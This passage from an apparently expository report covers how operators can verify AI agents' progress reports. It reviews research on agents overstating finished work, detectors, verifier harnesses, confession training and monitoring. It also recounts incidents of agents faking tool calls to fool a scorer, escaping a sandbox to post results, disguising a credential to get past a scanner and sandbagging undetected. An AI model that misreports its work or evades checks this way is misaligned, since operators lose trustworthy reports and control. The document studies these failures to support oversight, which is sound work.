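Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims in the first row and the incomplete reports in the second as misleading. By that definition, 80.4% of the reports on unfinished reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in only eight of its 82 unfinished runs, but in another 54 it did not mention that the review was incomplete. Checking only for false statements would have made it seem far more reliable than it was.

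The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, so an honest report did not indicate better work. But an operator who read the admission would have known that the remaining files still needed review.

Using subagents did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers required subagents in some runs and prohibited them in the rest. Agents that had to use subagents covered more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, the Claude models' reports were misleading more often than without subagents. The GPT models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading almost every time, with or without subagents. One possible reason is that the main agent repeats what its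 subagents tell it. Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 documentation that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

These percentages come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the folders by trial and error, mostly with Claude Opus, and found that smaller and simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. In a staged test, researchers can prove that a claim was false because they know exactly which files exist and which lines the agent received. They can also compare models on the same work, but the results don't show how often an operator would encounter false reports in ordinary use.

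### Reports from real programming sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They drew two separate samples, and the results answer different questions.

The first sample shows what kinds of false claims agents make. It contains 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The researchers compared each claim with the session records. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims are of more than one kind.

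| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see them all, but the page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without any test that isolated it |
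| Evidence from the wrong source or version | 8.3% | An agent reported that its fix was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version |

Many of these claims accompanied real work. In one case an agent merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user's request was unfinished. An operator who confirmed that the tests had passed might then have trusted the rest of the report.

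Some of the claims were overconfident without being plainly false. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it should now start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The agent could have accurately reported, in barely more words, that the plugin had started with a stand-in and that nobody had tried the real service.

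The second sample shows how common such claims are. Yang and colleagues chose 500 sessions at random and obtained 435 usable work reports. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and more than one in 100 of those 162. They counted only claims that went beyond the records. Counting reports that left something out would probably have raised the share.

The evidence from real sessions also has limits. The researchers could judge a claim only if the surviving records settled it. The developers had all chosen to log their sessions, and sessions whose results they threw away may be missing. They also worked on public projects, and company work may differ. Still, more than a third is a high rate for reports that people were using to decide what to accept.

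Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims from a report and check them against the records that preceded it for the kinds of error in the table. They compared FaithDetector with the same model given only a request to find unfaithful claims, using 2,356 claims they had already labelled.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 87% | 60% |
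| Share of alarms that were right | 91% | 79% |

FaithDetector did much better than the monitors in Sun and colleagues' tests, but its task was easier. It checks statements the agent has made, while those monitors had to find decisions an agent might never have mentioned. Unfaithful claims were also common in this set, and the published rates imply that they made up about a fifth of the total. If only one claim in 50 were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than half of the claims it flagged would be unfaithful. The researchers also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes.

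### What users complain about

Yang and colleagues studied programmers, and their first sample contains only problems that a user noticed and raised in the session. Public complaints cover a wider range of problems but give less evidence about each. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities. They used a language model to help find 6,623 accounts of an agent handling delegated work in a way the user had not expected.

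In 10.3% of these accounts, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Less often, agents misdescribed the state of the files and systems they worked on, the tools they had, or the contents of a source. The errors could also make an agent look less capable than it was. One agent claimed that it could not send email, although it had a working connection to the user's Gmail account.

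The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents misreport their actions. People post about failures that annoyed them, and they cannot complain about a false "done" that they never discovered.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 regular users of agents to test how well complaints reflect experience. They first asked each person to recall an example of a failure, then showed them short descriptions of five kinds of failure. Neither the failures people recalled unprompted nor those most common on Reddit bore any relation to the ones people recognised from the descriptions. The clearest case was excessive praise, which 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced but none of the 73 had mentioned unprompted. Unwarranted confidence was also familiar to 13 of the 17 people who read about it.

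Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the more serious ones tended to be rated harder to notice. People rated an agent misreporting its own actions as both serious and hard to notice. Each failure received only 14 to 17 ratings, so the order of individual failures is uncertain. The ratings are also opinions, and people may assume that a hidden failure must be serious. But if the ratings are accurate, complaints underrepresent the most serious false reports.

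### Lost context and forgotten duties

Agents in long runs surely make some false reports because they have lost the information they need, but this cannot explain most of the results above. An agent whose harness has compacted the first day of a run may not be able to tell which files it read that morning, and the compaction studies found that summaries drop instructions. But the files in each OverclaimBench task fitted within every model's context window. In StageIF, the models reported well at the end of the conversation, the point farthest from the instruction, and telling them the true stage made little difference. None of these studies followed agents through days of work with repeated compaction, where loss of context is likely to matter more.

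Another possibility is that the agent has the information but forgets to report it. The StageIF results partly support this. The reminder reduced omissions, and when Wang and colleagues took conversations where models had left out the tag and asked them separately and directly about the stage, the models answered correctly 98% of the time. However, the correct answer was always that the agent needed more information, so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored perfectly.

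When the models had to mark only their final reply, they did so 99% of the time. They could therefore carry an instruction through a whole conversation, which does not fit with simple forgetting. The researchers suggest that when a tool is available and the next step is obvious, models tend to take the step instead of reporting. This would explain why reports went missing mainly in the middle of the work, but the researchers did not test the idea directly.

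Forgetting also doesn't explain reports that are wrong rather than missing. Wang and colleagues asked the same direct question of six models that had falsely reported a task as finished, and all 820 answers repeated the false claim. When the researchers deleted the original claim from the conversation, at most 0.6% of any model's answers were correct. An operator who suspects a false report will therefore learn little by asking the same agent whether it is sure.

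### Rewards for apparent success

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding attempts that a grader scores highly. If the grader sees mainly the final response, an agent that admits to reading only 30 of 50 files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all, so training would penalise the honest report. The effect should be strongest on long and tedious tasks, where doing the work takes more effort but claiming to have done it does not.

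The same behaviour could arise even if graders never rewarded a false claim. If the training tasks were easy enough for the agent to finish every time, it would always have done the work it reported as done. Training would have given it no reason to treat doing the work and reporting it done differently, and the difference would appear only when it failed to finish a task.

Some evidence supports this account. Overstated success was by far the most common kind of false claim in the programming sessions. Smyth and colleagues also report that OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, one of its earlier models, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports after 94% of their incomplete reviews. That could mean that the pressure comes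 from many parts of training, as Smyth and colleagues believe, or that learning to admit failure on impossible tasks did not teach the models to do so on tasks that were merely long.

Training a model to look successful does not explain the mid-task errors in τ²-bench well. A model trained that way should claim to be further along than it is, but most of the wrong tags there named an earlier stage. Such training is the most plausible explanation for overclaiming in final reports, though something else probably causes many errors in interim ones. Smyth and colleagues did not test the explanation. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with a grader that sees only the final report and one with a grader that checks it against the trace, and then compare what the two models report.

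### Deception

An agent deceives if it has the relevant facts and writes something false so that the reader will believe it. The studies described so far give little direct evidence of deception. In OverclaimBench, nobody asked the agents to protect a goal or hide a mistake, and in a fifth of the incomplete runs they admitted that the work was incomplete. The agents in Yang and colleagues' first sample admitted their errors when users challenged them, but the researchers had selected cases that contained an admission. Admissions are also weak evidence about sincerity, because agents tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

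Other tests put agents under more pressure. Smyth and colleagues describe a test where researchers broke the tools or removed the files that a task required, and agents hid the obstacle and reported success. Researchers have also simulated long working relationships. In LH-Deception, for instance, one model carries out a series of tasks for a supervisor model, and an auditor then searches the whole exchange for deception. Such simulations help researchers study misleading behaviour that builds up over many reports and might escape notice in any one of them. But the auditor must infer intent from behaviour, and a simulated supervisor may be easier or harder to fool than a person.

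The strongest evidence that agents sometimes falsify records deliberately, rather than just losing track of their work, comes from a 2026 incident. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's investigation, as Smyth and colleagues report it, the agents expected the test's scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. However, those agents were trying to beat a scoring system, and nobody has shown that agents often do the same in ordinary office or programming work.

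Researchers could test for insincerity in ordinary work by giving an agent the same unfinished task under two conditions, one with reason to think the operator will check its report and one without. If the agent admitted that the work was unfinished only when it expected a check, forgetfulness would be a poor explanation. This result would not prove intent, though, because a habit learned in training might produce the same pattern.

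An operator can often respond to a false report without knowing its cause. A false claim that 14,000 customers are in the new database needs the same correction whether the agent miscounted or lied. The cause matters more when the operator decides what evidence to trust. An agent that overclaims out of habit leaves a trace that contradicts its report, as the agents in OverclaimBench did, so comparing the two reveals the error. But an agent that deceives may also alter the trace if it can.

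## How a report can be checked

An operator who doubts a report could read the whole trace, but the report was supposed to save that work. Other checks take less effort, but they differ in which false statements they detect, and most are poor at detecting facts the agent left out.

### Reading the state from the environment

The most direct check is to get the fact without going through the agent. In the record migration, the harness can count the rows in both databases, open the sent emails folder and get a list of past sessions from the test server. Wang and colleagues checked agents' progress tags this way in fresh copies of a simulated environment, but a company's harness usually has to query the live systems.

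*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of such queries. It is a harness for agents that operate a desktop computer, and its verifier has seven kinds of probe. The verifier can search a file for text, read the browser's current address, read the controls on the screen, inspect a spreadsheet, a document or a slide presentation, or run a short command. The commands come from a read-only list, so a check can't alter what it examines. Each probe returns true, false or no result.

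A probe checks only what it was written to check. Suppose the harness finds 2,000,000 rows in each database. The new one could still lack 14,000 customers if a failed first attempt had left 14,000 duplicates behind. Comparing customer IDs would reveal this. Wu and colleagues found real cases of the same problem, in which a probe checked a stand-in for the requirement or read out-of-date information. The harness should therefore repeat its probes just before it sends a report, and print the time beside each result.

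Some facts leave no record that the harness can read. It can see from the new database that 14,000 customers are missing, but not why, and it may not be able to read a promise that the agent typed into the supplier's own chat window. The harness also needs its own access to the systems, because if the agent runs the query and passes on the number, the harness is still relying on the agent's report.

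### Progress that a verifier has to confirm

StructAgent also prevents the agent from recording its own progress. It keeps three kinds of state:

- Requirements describe what the current part of the task still has to achieve.
- Values are facts that later steps will need, such as file paths and web addresses.
- Verified evidence is what the verifier found when it checked.

Each requirement is pending, verified or invalidated. A planner chooses the next subgoal, an actor attempts it, and a verifier examines the result. Only the verifier can change a requirement's status, and it can later withdraw a confirmation. In one task, the agent had to extract an image from a document and use it as the desktop wallpaper. The actor appeared to have exported the image, but the verifier found no file, so the requirement stayed pending until a later probe found the image on the disk. In another, the agent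 had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. It claimed to have finished when only eight were in place, and the final check kept the task open until all 21 were there.

A harness could print this state as the factual part of a summary. In the migration, the requirement to copy every record would have stayed pending from Saturday morning onward, regardless of what the agent wrote about a minor fix.

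Wu and colleagues tested StructAgent on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The table shows the share of tasks that each of three models completed, alone and in different harnesses.

| Model | Alone | Best rival harness tested | StructAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 60.2% | 62.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | Not tested | 78.9% |

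StructAgent's gains over the bare models are large, but rival harnesses without verifier-controlled state achieved most of the same improvement. On tasks that span several programs, which are probably the closest to an operator's long projects, StructAgent did worse than the best rival with both Qwen models (44.5% against 54.0% with the larger one). Each task was run only once.

For an operator, the verifier's accuracy matters more than the number of tasks completed. Wu and colleagues compared the verifier's final verdicts on 354 runs with those of the benchmark's own checker. The verifier recognised 67% of the completed tasks with screenshots alone and 81% with the probes. But the published scores imply that in both versions only a little over 70% of its "done" verdicts were right. The probes led the verifier to reject fewer completed tasks, but they did little to make a "done" verdict more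 reliable.

The verifier can accept weak evidence or fail to notice that a later step has undone an earlier one. In an audit of 83 failed runs, Wu and colleagues traced 30% mainly to the verifier. The list of requirements can also be wrong. StructAgent derives it from the user's instruction, and if "copy every record" became "make sure the copied records pass validation", the verifier could correctly confirm that the requirement was met even if some records were never copied. The operator can guard against this by reading the list at the start of the run, when it is short.

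### A second model as writer or reviewer

A separate model could write the summary from the trace, or review the agent's draft. It made none of the decisions, so it has no incentive to make them look good. It can also read the operator's original instructions after compaction has removed them from the agent's context. However, it may repeat the agent's claims, much as main agents repeat what subagents report. The harness could reduce this risk by giving the model that writes the summary the tool calls and results without the agent's comments.

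A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on judging whether one statement follows from another, a task similar to checking a claim against its source. They made mistakes on the same items so often that together they gave about as much information as two independent judges. The panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than nine independent judges would have been, and the best single model did at least as well as the panel.

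The usual formula for the effective number of judges shows why adding more doesn't help. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two judges, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges worth two correspond to a ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only about 2.3. Two reviewers who each overlook one false claim in five would both overlook 4% of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.44 they would both overlook 11%.

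It's less clear whether using a second model from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models came from the same developer, and also when they were individually more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The difference may be due to the tasks. The earlier paper drew much of its evidence from multiple-choice questions, and the later one from judgements about which of two answers people would prefer, which is closer to reviewing a report. Even using a different type of model may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and specialised decision models shared errors, and that the language models repeated nearly all the confident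 mistakes of one decision model.

None of these studies tested models on agents' state summaries, but they suggest that giving a reviewer different evidence matters more than choosing one from a different developer. Two models from different developers may both accept the sentence "All records now pass validation" if they see nothing else, while a model that can also count the customers in the old database could notice that some are missing from the new one.

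### Linking each claim to the trace

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on how to record and connect what agents do. It distinguishes what influenced an agent from what supports the agent's claims. For example, a tool's output or a false note in memory can lead an agent to act without justifying the action.

The survey also distinguishes links by how they came to exist:

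| Origin | Who or what supplies the link | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The harness, automatically | The validation program ran at 04:40 on Saturday and produced a report with no errors |
| Inferred | A person or model, afterwards | The report shows that the copied records have the right format, but not that every customer is there |
| Declared | The agent itself | The agent cites the report as evidence that all records pass |

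Declared links are the weakest, because a source can be real and relevant without supporting the sentence that cites it. A program can confirm that the cited report exists and that the validation produced it. Someone still has to judge whether the report supports the sentence, and that judgement can be wrong.

More detailed logging can't replace that judgement. A log of each tool call already shows what ran and what came back. An engineer who wants to know whether a result changed the agent's decision has to rerun that part with the result altered or removed, or track how information moved through the run. Reviewers need a fixed standard of support, and some measure of how often they agree, to judge whether the result supports a claim. The survey recommends funding these checks before paying to record every word the model produces.

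Links expose unsupported claims, but every sentence in a report can be supported and the report can still omit the failed rehearsal. A program could list the tool results that no claim mentions, which would include the failed rehearsal. In a run of 900 steps, the list would also include hundreds of harmless results, so a person or model would still have to rank them.

The links also depend on a trace that has not been falsified. The survey found little sign that existing systems protect their records against later changes, for example with digital signatures. The faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident show why such protection matters. The harness should keep the trace where the agent has no permission to write. How well linking works as a whole is unknown, because the survey found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to action.

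### Getting agents to disclose their own faults

Agents sometimes have information that no outside check would find quickly, and a report would improve if they volunteered it. The simplest approach is to give them a place to put it. Rocchia (2026) tested this in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, using GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 invented logs. In each log, an agent ran one query and then a broader one that never returned a result. The user's question needed the broader result, so an accurate answer was that the data had not arrived.

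Rocchia asked the model to add a structured record to its answer, with a section for unresolved issues. In two rounds of 100 records each, 71 and then 70 records listed nothing as unresolved, even though a result was missing. The rest mentioned the missing result. Rocchia also compared the second-round records with the prose beside them, and in all 70 cases where the prose omitted the gap, the record did too. Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response" had more effect on the prose, reducing omissions from 73 to nine, though most answers still relied on the old data and only added a caveat. The experiment covers one model and one kind of gap, and Rocchia designed the form himself, but an empty "unresolved" section is weak evidence that everything is settled.

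OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to disclose more. On request, the model follows its main answer with a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the stated and implied instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

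OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess to about one violation in nine.

In a more revealing experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to fool the grader by printing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. But its confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

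In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up from OpenAI, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by comparing how hard it is to lie and to tell the truth. Suppose a false confession would fool the grader half the time. Honesty then earns a higher reward if the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time, and a true confession of cheating is easy to prove because the model can point to the trick. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, so developers could add confessions to ordinary training tasks.

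The argument is weaker when the confession reports no fault. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, objects that a grader would find "this is fine" as hard to verify as the original work. OpenAI's own results show a similar weakness, since most of the missed violations came from models that had misunderstood an instruction or hadn't noticed a mistake. An agent that believes the missing 14,000 customers don't matter may have nothing to confess. If compaction hasn't removed the instruction to copy every record, the format could still help, because it makes the agent return to that instruction.

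Barak and colleagues compared a newer version of the model before and after confession training. Training made the model much more likely to identify its misbehaviour as a failure to follow instructions. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a high score would prevent its release. In borderline cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid blocking its release. An operator with such a confession would know what had gone wrong but not how worrying it was.

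Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. An operator who plans to act on confessions needs to measure this rate for the model in use.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another method, which keeps the honest reporter separate from the working model by storing it as a persona in a small set of additional weights. These weights are switched off while the model does its main task, so training the persona can't make the model worse at its work. OpenAI's method carries that risk because it changes the weights that the model uses for everything. All these methods remain experimental, and published tests have focused more on single answers and short tasks than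 on runs lasting several days.

### Monitoring the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading this text for signs of misbehaviour can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone, but warned that the advantage might not last.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Even so,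 operators now have less reason to feel reassured when a monitor finds nothing suspicious in the model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

### What spot checks can find

An operator without time to check every claim can check a random sample. If a share p of the claims is false, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one false claim is

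1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10% and n at 22, this is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. The calculation assumes that the operator recognises every false claim in the sample. If the operator missed one in five, the chance would be 84%.

A sample of 22 is a good way to find out whether an agent's reports are generally unreliable. It's a poor way to find one particular error. Suppose a week of reports contains 200 claims, and the operator checks 22 of them:

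| False claims among the 200 | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 91% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 1 | 11% |

If only one of the 200 claims is false, the operator would have to check 180 of them to have a 90% chance of finding it. If the false claim is that the agent has not accepted a switchover date, missing it could cost £6,000, even if the other 199 are accurate. When a sample includes one false claim, the operator has found only that one, so in the first row of the table, many of the other 19 would probably remain.

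The operator should therefore check every claim about money, promises, deletions and permissions, and sample the rest at random. There are usually few enough of these serious claims to check them all, and the harness can check many of them automatically. Random sampling shows how far to trust the ordinary claims and prevents the agent from learning which of them will go unchecked. But a sample contains only claims the agent made, so sampling can't reveal omissions.

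### Claims with nothing outside to check

Claims such as "I considered the alternatives" and "This is the best approach" are hard to check because there is no file or database to compare them against. Wang and colleagues' survey treats an agent's stated reasons as declared links, since a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

The trace gives the claim some support. In the migration, it shows that the agent compared two repairs at 02:14, before editing the script at 02:16. However, the agent may have already chosen a repair when it wrote the comparison. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes continue writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A missing comparison would not disprove the claim either, because a model can weigh options without writing them down.

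Researchers test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by changing or removing that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, rephrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted, the model probably did not rely on the reasoning.

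A test that suits operators better is to change the factor that a model called decisive and see whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes this test. The migration agent said it rejected placeholder addresses because messages to them would bounce. An engineer could restore the save point from 02:14, add the fact that the supplier's system never sends messages to placeholders, and let the agent choose again. If it still skipped the 14,000 customers, bouncing messages were probably not the deciding reason. Because a model's choices vary from run to run, the engineer would need to run the test several times with the added fact and several times without it.

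This test is too much work for everyday claims, and passing it once proves little about the next task. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that how well stated reasoning matches actual reasoning depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. An operator can therefore realistically expect the summary to be true about counts, files and messages, but can't be as sure about the agent's reasons.

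It is usually better to ask the agent for a claim that is easier to check. Instead of saying "I considered the alternatives", the agent can list the options, its reason for rejecting each one and any test it ran. Instead of saying "This is the best approach", it can try both repairs on 1,000 of the affected records in a test copy and report what happened. The harness can check those results. They won't show whether losing 14,000 customers from the new system is worse than sending 14,000 messages that bounce, because that depends on what the retailer values. The agent should ask the operator to decide.

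## What the operator can do at a checkpoint

On Sunday evening, the operator of the record migration reads the better summary, checks a few figures and believes it. The 14,000 customers are still missing from the new database, and the agent's booking for Monday night still stands. The operator has to respond, and most responses require software built before the run begins.

| Response | Example from the migration | What the system needs |
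|---|---|---|
| Accept | Agree that the 14,000 can wait | A record of exactly what the operator accepted |
| Question | Ask which customers have no email address | Answers drawn from the trace and the databases |
| Correct | Tell the agent to include the 14,000 | A message that reaches the agent before its next action and survives compaction |
| Narrow authority | Forbid further emails to the supplier | Permissions that the harness enforces and can withdraw during a run |
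| Roll back | Return the new database to Saturday morning | A save point, and copies of the outside data that the agent has changed |
| Stop | End the run | Control over every process and subagent, and a safe state to leave things in |

An operator may accept one part of a summary and reject another, so a single "accept" button for the whole page is not enough. For example, an operator willing to leave out the 14,000 for now may still want to cancel the switchover.

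A correction is only text in the model's context, and the model may misapply it. It also has to reach any subagents still following the old instruction. Withdrawing the agent's access to email stops it from sending messages even if the model misapplies the correction, provided the agent has no other way to send them.

Rolling back can leave the agent with false beliefs. If the harness returns the agent to its save point from early Saturday, the agent loses its record of accepting the switchover, but the supplier still has the email. The agent might then book a second date. After a rollback, the harness should give the agent a list of effects that remain in the outside world.

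Stopping has a similar limit. Ending the program halfway through a copy could leave the new database with only half the customer records, and the retailer would still owe the supplier an answer about Monday.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case where several of these responses failed. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's public instructions were for entrants to post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and posted its results on GitHub.

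OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. It honestly told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner, but a control that examined one action at a time still did not detect the purpose of the sequence.

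OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also gave users a better view of what the agent had done and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause the session. When the monitor pauses a session, the user examines it and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the agent had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out, so the low rating seems to reflect luck as much as the severity of the action. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it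 restored access, but it published no detection rates.

An operator sometimes needs to stop a whole service rather than pause one session. On the day OpenAI published this account, it shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it later restored the service with significant new restrictions, and training fell sharply while teams adapted their work. Stopping a service also halts harmless work, so the operator still needs to be able to pause individual sessions.

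### Whether the agent should wait for a reply

A checkpoint can pause the run until the operator replies or let the agent carry on in the meantime. Suppose each hour of waiting costs d, and each hour of work that the operator later rejects costs c to repair. The operator rejects the work with probability q and takes w hours to reply. Pausing then costs dw, and continuing costs qcw on average, so pausing is better if

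qc > d

The reply time w appears on both sides and cancels out. If an hour of rejected work takes 30 minutes to repair and the operator rejects one report in ten, continuing adds an average of three minutes of repair per hour of work. An agent should probably continue if its deadline is that evening, but it loses almost nothing by waiting if it is a day ahead of schedule.

The comparison changes if the next action would do all its damage, D, at once. Pausing is then better if

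qD > dw

When the agent is waiting for approval, a quick reply matters because it reduces the cost of the pause. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the operator would reject a booking that costs £6,000 to cancel, waiting is worthwhile unless the delay costs more than £600.

Conditions can change during either kind of checkpoint. If the migration agent waits, new customers may register in the old database, so the agent has to check its figures again before it resumes. If the agent keeps working, the operator may reply to a state that no longer exists. For example, "Go back to the previous copy" could mean a different copy by the time the agent reads it. The harness should attach each reply to the version of the summary that the operator read, and ask again if the relevant facts have changed.

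### When nobody answers

An agent can also announce what it intends to do and go ahead unless somebody objects, which engineers call management by exception. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested an extreme version with simulated drones, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. They note that an operator can take from seconds to minutes to realise that a drone needs attention, so the time for a veto may run out first. Even an eight-hour window may expire before the operator sees the announcement, for example if it opens when they go to bed.

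How much silence reveals depends on whether the operator has read the report. Let q be the chance that the operator would object after understanding it, and a the chance that they read and understand it in time. Suppose they always reply if they object. The chance that a silent operator would have objected is then

q(1 − a) / (1 − qa)

If q is 20% and a is 90%, there is a 2% chance that a silent operator has an objection. If a is 50%, the chance is 11%. If the operator is certain not to see the report, the chance stays at 20%, because the operator would be silent either way.

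For work that the agent can easily undo, 11% may be acceptable. Suppose instead that the migration agent writes on Sunday evening that, unless the operator objects, it will delete the old database at midnight to save storage fees. That database holds the only records of the 14,000 missing customers. Saving one night's storage fees doesn't justify even a 2% chance of deleting those records against the operator's wishes, so the agent should wait for an explicit yes. If the operator accepted an earlier plan before anybody knew that those customers were missing from the copy, that acceptance would not be enough.

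Irreversible actions appear to be rare, so waiting for the operator's approval before each one should be practical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls made by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would need about four approvals in a run of 540 steps. At two minutes each, these would take the operator under ten minutes, compared with 18 hours for approving every step. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls one at a time and may have missed harm that builds up over several calls.

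Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If the operator still hasn't replied just before noon on Monday, keeping the booking exposes the retailer to the £6,000 charge, while cancelling gives up a slot that the supplier may not offer again. The operator should cover such cases in the standing decisions, with a rule such as "cancel unless I have confirmed by 11:00" and the name of a colleague to call. Without a rule, cancelling seems the better choice here, because it is free before noon and withdraws a promise that the agent had no authority to make.

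### How people approve and interrupt agents

Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, users approve each action, but they can switch to full automatic approval. They can also interrupt a turn, meaning the work Claude does from when it starts until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
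| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in, but the figures fit other explanations too. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance, and some people may be changing a default setting they never wanted. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

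Most of these users were probably still at their desks, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even in January 2026 only one turn in a thousand ran for more than about 45 minutes. The data therefore describe people who could watch the agent and provide little evidence about operators who return after eight hours.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of the time to get approval. A checkpoint with only "approve" and "reject" buttons would not support most of these exchanges.

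On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not ask at the right moments.

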